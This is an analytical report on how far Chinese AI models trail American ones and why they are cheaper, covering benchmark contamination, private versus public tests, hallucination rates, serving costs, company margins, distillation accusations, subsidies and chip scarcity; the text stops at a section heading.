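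The fall from eight months to 95 days in mid-2026 is partly due to a change of measure, since the two scales aren't interchangeable. But K3 was a big step. According to Mozilla, the gap between the best open and closed models was 5 ECI points on 1 September, compared with an average of 8 between January and May.

Averages over longer periods show little steady narrowing of the gap. By Epoch's estimates, the average lag of open models was three months from the start of 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. In May, CAISI found that the American lead tended to stay at roughly eight months. Only AISI's cybersecurity results show a clear narrowing, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and they cover just two open models from 2026.

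The record looks more like repeated catching up than a steadily shrinking lag. A strong Chinese release cuts the lag to a few months, and the lag then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is the shortest in the table, but two quick releases in a row from one company, Moonshot, are not yet enough to establish a trend.

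## Do the benchmarks overstate how close they are?

Public benchmarks probably make the Chinese models look a few months closer to the Western ones than they are. In May 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed models by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. But some Chinese models score near the top on tests with secret questions, so inflated scores can't fully explain their success.

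### How a score can flatter a model

Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train on text collected from the web, which includes many published test questions and close copies of them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test without memorised answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) cites research by the data company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' results on GSM8K, a widely used maths test.

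A developer can also train a model on the kinds of task in popular tests without using the actual questions. The model then improves more on the tests than on other work. Secret questions don't reveal this, because the model does well on any new question of a familiar type. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) noted many complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 towards benchmarks, though software faults may have caused some of the model's odd behaviour. Western companies face similar accusations. Critics said that Meta used special versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings and may have trained it on test questions, which Meta disputed.

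Easy tests hide differences between good models. In early 2026 the 15 best models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam, all scored between 87% and 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 tied with GPT-5 at 87.1%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, K2.5 did worse than Grok 4, an American model about six months older.

Developers also choose which results to publish. V4 Pro looked about six months closer to the American models on DeepSeek's own tests than on CAISI's. This doesn't mean DeepSeek misreported anything. CAISI reran one of the company's tests, GPQA-Diamond, to check its own set-up, and got the same result.

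Two of CAISI's coding tests show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. SWE-bench Verified, which is public, asks models to fix bugs in real software, while PortBench, which is private, asks them to rewrite programs.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
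| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

DeepSeek's score dropped 30 points from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped 32. A simpler explanation than contamination is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones, while all four models score within eight points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may still have helped some of them on the public test.

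### Public tests and private tests

The best evidence comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, by Ihle (2026), who runs a private machine-learning test called WeirdML. For each benchmark, Ihle set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months for each.

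The 17 benchmarks produced about 110 such gaps. On both the public and private tests, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results from July 2024 onwards.

The larger gap on private tests suggests that the developers of open models trained on test questions, tuned their models to the tests, or both. But the public and private tests also cover different skills. The public ones are mostly exam questions and coding tasks, while the private ones include research mathematics, abstract puzzles and very long tasks. Chinese models may be weaker at these. The analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations, because all three tests in its "reasoning" category were private.

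Several other problems would make the private gap look too large:

- Evaluators often send private tests to independent hosts that promise not to keep the questions. If a host runs an open-weight model badly, as a few hosts of GLM-5.3 did, the model's score drops.
- Some private tests are not completely private. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the ARC puzzles pass through the developers' own APIs during testing. Both would favour closed models.
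- The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Evaluators test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.

One reader of the analysis also objected that it had little recent data on Chinese models. The latest Chinese model METR had measured was a Kimi K2 model from November 2025, and the latest on ARC-AGI-2 was Kimi K2.5 from January. CAISI had tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and got 46%, but the analysis left that result out because CAISI's set-up differed from the official one. Including it would have added gaps of about five months between V4 Pro and some American models, and eight or nine months between V4 Pro and others.

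K2.5 appears ten months behind on one test because the method records the full length of a gap on the date an open model closes it. The model passed a level that closed models had reached ten months earlier, but it was less far behind on other levels.

The analysis suggests, as speculation, that the gap is even larger on real work. Developers of open models may also tune them for the kinds of task found in private tests, and these models probably get less real use by large companies than OpenAI's or Anthropic's do. The analysis came out before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so its estimate of 8 to 10 months may no longer hold.

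### What Moonshot left out of its table

Moonshot's launch announcement for Kimi K3 gave 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. The exceptions were three tests of office and tool use and both versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test.

K3's 30 wins over Opus 4.8 in 35 tests are less impressive than they sound. Twelve of the wins were on image tests, which don't matter to a buyer who works only with text. Five tests appear twice, once with tools and once without, and three were Moonshot's own. K3 won all three, so without them it would have beaten Opus 4.8 on 27 of 32. Some tests were also so easy that they barely separated the models. On MathVision with tools, all five models scored between 96.8% and 98.6%.

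The comparisons were mostly fair where they can be checked. Moonshot AI ran K3 on the DeepSWE coding test with its own agent software and got 67.5, while the rivals' scores came from a public leaderboard. K3 got 67.3 with the leaderboard's standard software, so the choice of software hardly mattered. Claude Fable 5 may have scored lower because Anthropic's system sends the weaker Opus 4.8 some of the requests that Fable 5 refuses.

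The choice of tests mattered more. scaling01 noted that the table has no tests of cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics, and that two-thirds of the tests involve images or agents. K3 did much worse in independent tests of two of these areas. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. In cybersecurity, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 scored 32% on the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.8 had scored 38% in an earlier CAISI report. The two rounds aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, but K3 was probably behind Opus 4.8, which it had beaten on 30 of Moonshot's 35 tests.

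Independent test results are largely consistent with Moonshot's on the kinds of work it did include. On the Intelligence Index, K3 scored one point more than Opus 4.8. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was less than two months behind the American models on that index and four to five months behind on the ECI, which gives more weight to hard tests. Moonshot itself listed a "noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among K3's limitations.

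### Where "17.5% to 0.3%" comes from

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reported that the gap between American and Chinese models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Articles often present these figures as the gap between American and Chinese AI in general, but the Index also reported gaps on three other tests.

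| Test | What it covers | Gap at end of 2023 (points) | Gap at end of 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions about images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short coding problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The gap narrowed on all four tests, so the trend was real, but the size of the gap depended on the test. MMLU had the smallest gap at the end of 2024, while the gap on MMMU fell from 13.5 to 8.1. MMLU was also too easy by then to separate the best models clearly. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on it and nine points apart on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Stanford also relied partly on scores reported by the companies and assumed they were accurate.

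The 2026 edition instead compares the two countries by their models' ratings on Arena, a blind-voting site. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI described this 39-point difference as a 2.7% gap and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

A percentage of an Arena rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena had started everyone 1,000 points higher, the same gap would be 1.6%. It is more useful to convert the difference into votes:

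1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%.

In a direct comparison, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, not counting ties. That lead is small, but on Stanford's figures the rating gap had grown from 5 points in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 almost caught OpenAI's o1. The 2025 edition had put that month's gap at 23 points. The later edition used ratings adjusted for the style of the answers, which probably explains the difference.

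News outlets sometimes mix the two editions. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% and compared this with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are actually exam results from the end of 2023, while the 2.7% comes from votes. The range also leaves out the 13.5-point gap on MMMU.

Newer percentages are no easier to compare, and a percentage is of little use without the test's name and date. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. They seem to have used LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%. A month later, after new tests by Artificial Analysis, the headline of VnExpress' *Mô hình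 AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) suggested that Chinese open models might be weaker than previously estimated.

### Strong results that are hard to fake

AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, is the strongest evidence that the ability of Moonshot AI's K3 is real, because Artificial Analysis keeps all the tasks private. On 21 July, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1,543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1,574. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,501 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,347. K3 met 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and about 42% for Sol. It was weaker on presentation, where it scored below Sol and Opus 4.8.

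K3's predecessor, K2.6, scored 816 points, 727 fewer than K3. Memorisation can't explain the gain because Moonshot had never seen the tasks, though it may have trained K3 on similar office work. That would be a real improvement for a buyer who wants a model for office work, but it wouldn't show that K3 is equally strong at other tasks.

Private questions also don't stay private for ever, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's own API sends the developer the questions. Artificial Analysis tested K3 this way. Testing any closed American model also reveals the questions to its developer, so this doesn't favour either side.

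Blind votes are harder to prepare for than an exam because the voters write their own requests. On Arena's ranking for website coding, K3 had 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618 (The Decoder). By the same formula as above, voters would choose K3 over Fable 5 about 57% of the time. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking.

Votes also have weaknesses. People may prefer an answer because it is longer, looks better or comes first, even if it is less accurate. A 2025 study cited by Stanford HAI found that companies could test several private versions of a model on Arena, and that training on Arena-style conversations raised a model's results on tests based on Arena. Votes are more convincing for website design, where appearance is part of the job, than they would be for legal advice.

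Reports from working developers are mixed. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), after CAISI published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, some programmers on the forum Hacker News said the model was at the frontier on advanced academic problems for a fraction of the cost. Several said they had moved to the smaller V4 Flash without noticing any loss of quality. Commenters in one popular thread called CAISI's evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to its choice of tests. CAISI chose the tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek had failed them, but they may still be unlike everyday work.

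These reports show that the models are good enough for some jobs, which can be true however far they are behind the frontier. One developer with access to Claude Opus 4.6 still sometimes used Qwen 3.6 27B, because a weaker model needs closer supervision, which makes it easier to keep understanding the code. A task that both models can do won't show which is stronger. The Ruby on Rails test, in which GLM-5.3 Flash matched Grok 4.6, is a more careful example.

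In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert takes a position between the two sides. He presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to look close behind. But he considers their models strong and calls it naive to explain their results by overfitting alone. He expects open models to stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. This fits K3's results, which are strong in coding and weak in advanced mathematics.

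### What OpenRouter traffic measures

By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese. Developers there can switch models by editing a line of code, so they have little reason to stay with one that doesn't work. Their heavy use of Chinese models is therefore good evidence that those models are worth the price.

Use on OpenRouter is weak evidence that Chinese models are as capable as the best Western ones. Many of OpenRouter's users are developers who look for low prices, and most of K3's traffic there in late November went to cheap endpoints. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google don't appear in its figures. Lambert found that OpenRouter's data on open models broadly matched other measures of their use, but this doesn't help compare them with closed models.

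OpenRouter also measures share in tokens, so a model that uses more tokens for the same job gets a larger share. On the Intelligence Index, K3 at maximum effort used 3.3 times as many output tokens as Claude Opus 5 at medium effort, for almost the same score. If customers gave both models equal amounts of that work, K3 would account for 77% of their combined output tokens.

The ranking also changes quickly. By mid-September the most used model on OpenRouter was American.

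### Hallucination rates

A headline score can hide how often a model makes things up. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that the model can decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. A model that always declined when it didn't know would have a rate of zero.

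K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6, although its overall index score rose by 13 points. The table shows the expected outcomes for 100 questions, calculated from Artificial Analysis's accuracy and hallucination rates.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 28 |
| Declined | 41 | 26 |
| Share of given answers that were wrong | 44% | 37% |

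K3's hallucination rate rose mainly because it declined to answer less often. It gave about two more wrong answers per 100 questions than K2.6 and 13 more correct ones, so its answers were more likely to be right. But when K3 couldn't answer correctly, it was less likely to decline, which matters if nobody checks its answers.

The overall index barely reflects K3's higher hallucination rate. With the version 5 weights, that rate would lower K3's score by 0.6 points, while its better accuracy would raise it by 1.3.

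Some Chinese models guess less often. GLM-5.2 has a hallucination rate of about 26% and Qwen 3.8 27B about 29%, both well below K3's, although they know fewer of the answers.

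## Why can Chinese developers charge less?

Chinese developers spend far less on research than the leading American companies, and the two specialist AI firms listed in Hong Kong, Z.ai and MiniMax, have thinner margins than OpenAI. Their models are also cheap to run, but this explains less of the price gap than people often assume, because American companies can use most of the same methods to cut running costs.

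The price of a token has three parts:

price = cost of serving the token + contribution to research and training + profit.

The serving cost is mostly rent on the chips that process the tokens. The cost of research and training stays the same however many tokens the developer sells. Profit can be negative, in which case investors cover the loss.

Company accounts usually combine the last two parts in the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 to serve. A developer with a gross margin of 30% charges $1 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = $1.43, and one with a margin of 85% charges $6.67. The second price is 4.7 times the first for the same work, so a model with a low price isn't necessarily cheap to run.

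### What it costs to serve a token

To process a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled how long each step takes. For a dense model and a short text, the time per token is roughly the longer of these two:

reading time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (requests in the batch × memory speed)

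arithmetic time = 2 × parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

A batch is a group of requests that the chip processes together. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch, so a bigger batch makes reading cheaper per request, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes a second. The two times are equal at a batch of

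(2 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 300 requests.

A chip that served one request at a time would spend about 300 times as long on each token as a chip that served many together, so a model with many users costs much less per token to run than the same model with few.

Developers can charge less for a model that uses few of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture of experts, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion, so it does less than 5% of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. Its memory reads fall by less, because the requests in a batch use different experts. Each layer picks 6 of 256 experts for each token. If the picks are independent, a batch of b requests uses, on average, a share of 1 − (1 − 6/256)^b of the layer's experts.

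| Requests in the batch | Experts the chips must read | Experts read per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 130 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 232 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 254 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 0.26 |

Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the same problem for DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token but may have to load nearly all of them for a large batch. A sparse model therefore needs more simultaneous users than a dense one to be cheap to run. Unlike a popular API, a single company's server usually doesn't have enough users, which is one reason so few companies would save money by running V4.1 Flash themselves.

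DeepSeek gets large batches by spreading the experts over many machines, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each chip holds only a few experts and receives the tokens that need them from a very large pool of requests. But the chips have to send each other a lot of data. With V4, they start computing for the first experts while the data for the next ones is still arriving. DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times in general use (*DeepSeek-V4*, technical report, 2026).

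Erdil's model estimates that, with H100 chips at $2 an hour, DeepSeek V3 costs $1.10 per million output tokens and Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, costs $1.31. V3 has two-thirds more parameters but generates text nearly twice as fast. Real costs can be lower. LMSYS, a group that develops open-source AI software, ran V3 on 12 rented servers and got 22,300 output tokens a second from each (*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). At $16 an hour per server, that is $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price at the time. Erdil's estimate is higher partly because it assumes customers will pay much more for fast answers, which need smaller batches.

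**Separate chips for reading and writing.** A model can process a whole prompt at once, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. Erdil estimates that a chip uses about 17% of its arithmetic capacity when writing with Llama 3 70B and probably 50% or more when reading. By this reasoning, input should cost about a third as much as output. LMSYS used separate groups of chips for reading and writing, so it could run each group in the way that suited its job.

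**Compressed and sparse attention.** To generate each token, a model uses information from the earlier text, a step called attention. It stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, known as the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In long conversations, reading this cache can be the largest cost. Mistral Large 2, a dense model from France, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. With a 100,000-token prompt, the chips read 36 gigabytes for every token they generate, and Erdil calculates that this alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, so the same reading costs about $1.

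V4 shrinks the cache further by alternating two kinds of layer. In V4 Flash, one kind merges every four tokens into a single entry and uses only the 512 entries most relevant to each new token. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens in full. In a million-token text, the first kind uses 512 of about 250,000 entries, and the second uses all of its roughly 7,800. DeepSeek found that at this length V4 Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic per token as the older V3.2 and 7% as much cache. The larger V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic and 10% as much cache. The savings are smaller on short texts.

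**Reusing the cache.** For cached input, the provider loads these entries from storage. V4's compressed entries are small enough to keep on disk, which is much cheaper than memory on the chip. The uncompressed entries for recent tokens take up about eight times as much space, so DeepSeek can recalculate them when needed instead of storing them. For V4 Flash, which has 43 layers, this means reprocessing 128 × 43 ≈ 5,500 tokens, or about 6% of the 95,000 tokens repeated in the earlier example of an agent step. DeepSeek's 98% discount on cached input looks technically plausible, although nobody outside the company can check whether the price covers its costs.

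**Lower precision.** Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the amount of data to read. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit. DeepSeek trained V4 to work with 4-bit numbers in its experts, which hold most of the parameters.

Providers pay rent even on idle chips, so using more of their capacity lowers the cost per token. TechNode reported estimates by the bank UBS that the industry uses about 40% to 50% of its chip capacity, while the best Chinese providers use more than 70%. Going from 45% to 70% would cut the cost per token by about 36%. Better software also gets more work out of each chip. SemiAnalysis found that V4 ran very poorly on AMD chips at first, but AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days of its release.

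Most of these methods are public, so they don't give Chinese companies a permanent advantage. UBS estimates that some American models activate 15% to 30% of their parameters, compared with up to about 10% for the Chinese ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these figures, and the American open-weight models Inkling and Ergo activate only 4% to 5%. OpenAI also said it could cut its prices in the summer because it had made its models cheaper to serve, according to *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

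Independent hosts' prices are a useful check on serving costs, because hosts pay nothing towards training an open-weight model unless its licence requires it. By late November, several hosts were selling Kimi K3 well below Moonshot's $15 output price, so that price probably covers much more than serving.

### How much research does the price have to cover?

The idea that Chinese companies can train a leading model for a few million dollars comes mostly from DeepSeek V3. In its technical report on the model, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

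2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

With the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, that is about 57 days of training. The figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and would cost another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these figures, and it also uses the servers for other models and for its customers. Still, the company clearly needed much more than $5.6 million to be able to train V3.

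Many articles wrongly compared the $5.6 million with an American company's total spending, which for OpenAI reached $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). A fairer comparison is with another single training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He argued that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. On those figures, V3 was cheap, but not much cheaper than expected from that trend.

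A similar figure for V4 Pro would be about three times as high. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, and V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion. The ratio of computing is

(49 × 33) ÷ (37 × 14.8) ≈ 3,

which means about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at the same rent and efficiency. This leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as maths or coding, and then combined them into one.

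Company accounts are a better guide to what it costs to keep up. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $318 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, a third more than a year earlier (杨, 2026, *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*). MiniMax spent $297 million, more than twice as much as a year earlier (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). OpenAI spent $8.6 billion in the first quarter (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*), more than fifty times as much per month as either Chinese company.

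Research spending is therefore the clearest difference between Chinese and Western developers. UBS estimates that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, which is consistent with this.

In Interconnects, Lambert suggests that Chinese companies can charge less partly because they concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper than trying new approaches, on which American companies spend heavily. Chinese researchers may also earn less, and their companies have less computing power. When Lambert joked to researchers at Moonshot that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand top Nvidia chips, they were shocked. Lambert doubts that outsiders will ever learn how much each reason matters.

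### How large are the margins?

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed calculation for one day in early 2025, when it served 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens (The Decoder). At $2 an hour per chip, the computing cost $87,072. DeepSeek then worked out what it would have earned if every customer had paid the full price of its R1 model, which was $0.14 per million tokens for cached input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. About 56% of the input came from the cache, so the revenue would have been

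342,000 × $0.14 + 266,000 × $0.55 + 168,000 × $2.19 ≈ $562,000.

The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* gives the result in its headline. The 545% is profit as a percentage of cost. As a share of revenue, the usual way of stating a margin, it is

($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $562,027 ≈ 85%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower than the theoretical figure because its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and customers got a discount at night. The theoretical profit, which leaves out research and salaries, comes to about $173 million a year. SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's spending on servers comes to about $640 million a year when spread over four years. Even with an 85% margin, sales on that scale would not have paid for the company's servers.

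The 85% figure is also much higher than the margins of the listed Chinese companies. UBS estimates that Chinese developers make gross margins of 20% to 40% on API sales. The table shows the published figures for Z.ai and MiniMax and the figures OpenAI gave its shareholders.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | January–June 2026 | 954 million yuan | 26% | $2.23 |
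| MiniMax | January–June 2026 | $117 million | 18% | $2.55 |
| OpenAI | January–March 2026 | $5.7 billion | 39% | $1.51 |

All three companies earn more from customers than it costs to serve them, but they spend more on research than their entire revenue. The Chinese companies' customers pay for a smaller share of the research.

Z.ai's margin fell from 50% a year earlier, according to 虎嗅's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). The company used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own servers, but now earns 86% from its API and related online services, where margins are lower. MiniMax's margin was up from 12% a year earlier but down from 34% in the second half of 2025. MiniMax also sells video and consumer apps, so its margin is a weaker guide to the price of its language models.

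If serving a million tokens cost each company $1, their margins would give prices of $1.22 for MiniMax, $1.36 for Z.ai and $1.64 for OpenAI. The difference in margins would make OpenAI only 20% to 35% more expensive. However, OpenAI's margin covers the whole company and may include the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, so its margin on API sales could be higher.

Anthropic's margin may be much higher. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* covers the company's filing to go public in October. If the 85% is a gross margin comparable with the others, Anthropic's customers would pay $6.67 for the same $1 of serving, or 4.9 times Z.ai's price. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 2.9 times as much as GLM-5.3 for input and 4.5 times as much for output, so margin alone could account for the whole gap, even if Opus 5.5 cost no more to run. The comparison is rough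 because companies differ in what they count as the cost of serving. Anthropic's positive cash flow, despite heavy research spending, also fits a wide margin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Did the Chinese companies copy American models?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do it with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it combined V4's specialist models. American companies object when competitors distill their models, usually in breach of the terms of service.

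In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI complained to American lawmakers about DeepSeek that month. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, but they can see their own customers' traffic, which outsiders can't.

Distillation could lower the part of the price that covers development, because a developer that learns from a finished model needs fewer experiments and less expensive training data. It doesn't make the model cheaper to run. The size of the saving is uncertain. If each had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. But post-training uses much less text than pretraining, so good examples could matter more there than this fraction suggests.

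Lambert argues that Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to have contributed more than a relatively small amount. Moonshot improved K3's architecture and training in ways it couldn't have copied from Claude's answers. Anthropic's numbers also fit poorly with the idea that distillation explains low prices. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which had the lowest prices of the three for most of the following months. Distillation probably saved some research money, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason Chinese models are cheap.

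### Do subsidies and cheap electricity explain the prices?

The Chinese state supports AI. Funds belonging to several cities, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, invested in Z.ai in 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. In July 2026, Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI and to spreading it around the world. Lambert thinks Chinese officials want people to adopt the technology first and expect companies to profit later, as happened with cars and solar panels.

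Cheap electricity can explain only a small part of the lower prices. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $0.11 an hour, less than 6% of a $2 hourly rent. Halving the electricity price would cut the cost of serving a token by about 3%. The saving is larger on less efficient chips, which need more power for the same work.

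State investment is harder to assess, because it can cover a company's losses without appearing in the cost of serving a token. It would let Z.ai recover less of its research spending from customers, which is consistent with its accounts. But private investors cover American companies' losses on a much larger scale. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. American hosts sell Chinese open-weight models at prices close to the developers' own without Chinese electricity or subsidies, so neither can be essential to the low serving cost.

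### Are Chinese developers selling below cost?

Whether Chinese developers sell below cost depends on which costs are counted. If research costs are included, Z.ai and MiniMax sell below cost, and so does OpenAI. If only the cost of running the models is counted, Z.ai sold its online services below cost in the first half of 2025, when their gross margin was negative, but the margin was positive a year later. Some of the earlier loss may have come from renting more chips than Z.ai could yet use, as often happens with a new service.

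The evidence against large subsidies today is fairly strong. MiniMax's and Z.ai's margins are thin but positive, and DeepSeek's low prices have been consistent with outsiders' costs since LMSYS's experiment in 2025. Hosts that have no reason to lose money to win users for DeepSeek or Moonshot also sell access to those companies' models at low prices. The price increases of 2026 are further evidence, since a company giving up profit to win users doesn't usually double its prices while demand is growing.

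DeepSeek may well have meant its temporary spring discount on V4 Pro to attract users, but its decision to make the discount permanent suggests it could accept the lower price, at least until August.

### Scarce chips push prices up

Chinese developers have trouble getting enough chips. The US restricts exports of the most powerful ones, and DeepSeek used the H800 for V3, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. The US banned exports of the H800 too in October 2023. Lambert reports that Chinese companies still get a meaningful amount of computing power for training, partly by getting round the controls, but have much less than their American rivals.

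A chip shortage raises the real cost of serving a customer. When all its chips are busy, a developer can accept another request only by delaying someone else's or by taking chips away from research. The $2 rent in the calculations above then understates the cost. If scarcity pushed the rent to $3, serving the same request would cost half as much again.

Demand grew quickly in 2026. MiniMax's chief executive said its customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, according to 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). Soon after Moonshot launched K3, requests nearly filled its servers and it had to stop accepting new subscribers, though it kept the API open. UBS also considers computing capacity the main constraint on Chinese providers.

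DeepSeek charges double during Chinese office hours, as one would expect from a company short of chips. The higher price encourages customers to move work that can wait to quieter times. In 2025 DeepSeek was already switching idle chips to research at night, so serving a customer then took chip time from research but didn't mean turning away another paying customer.

Scarcity is only one reason for the higher prices. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor and costs more to run. UBS analysts took its price as a sign that customers will pay extra for a strong Chinese model. If they are right, part of the increase is profit. Financial results for the second half of the year should show whether margins rose along with prices.

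Chinese companies are spending heavily to get more computing power. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% to 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and Tencent's rose 176% to 52.8 billion yuan. Alibaba also raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling new shares to pay for AI. DeepSeek has tested its faster method of running mixture-of-experts models on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as on Nvidia's, which gives it a supply of chips that American export rules don't directly control.

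## Will the price difference and the capability gap last?

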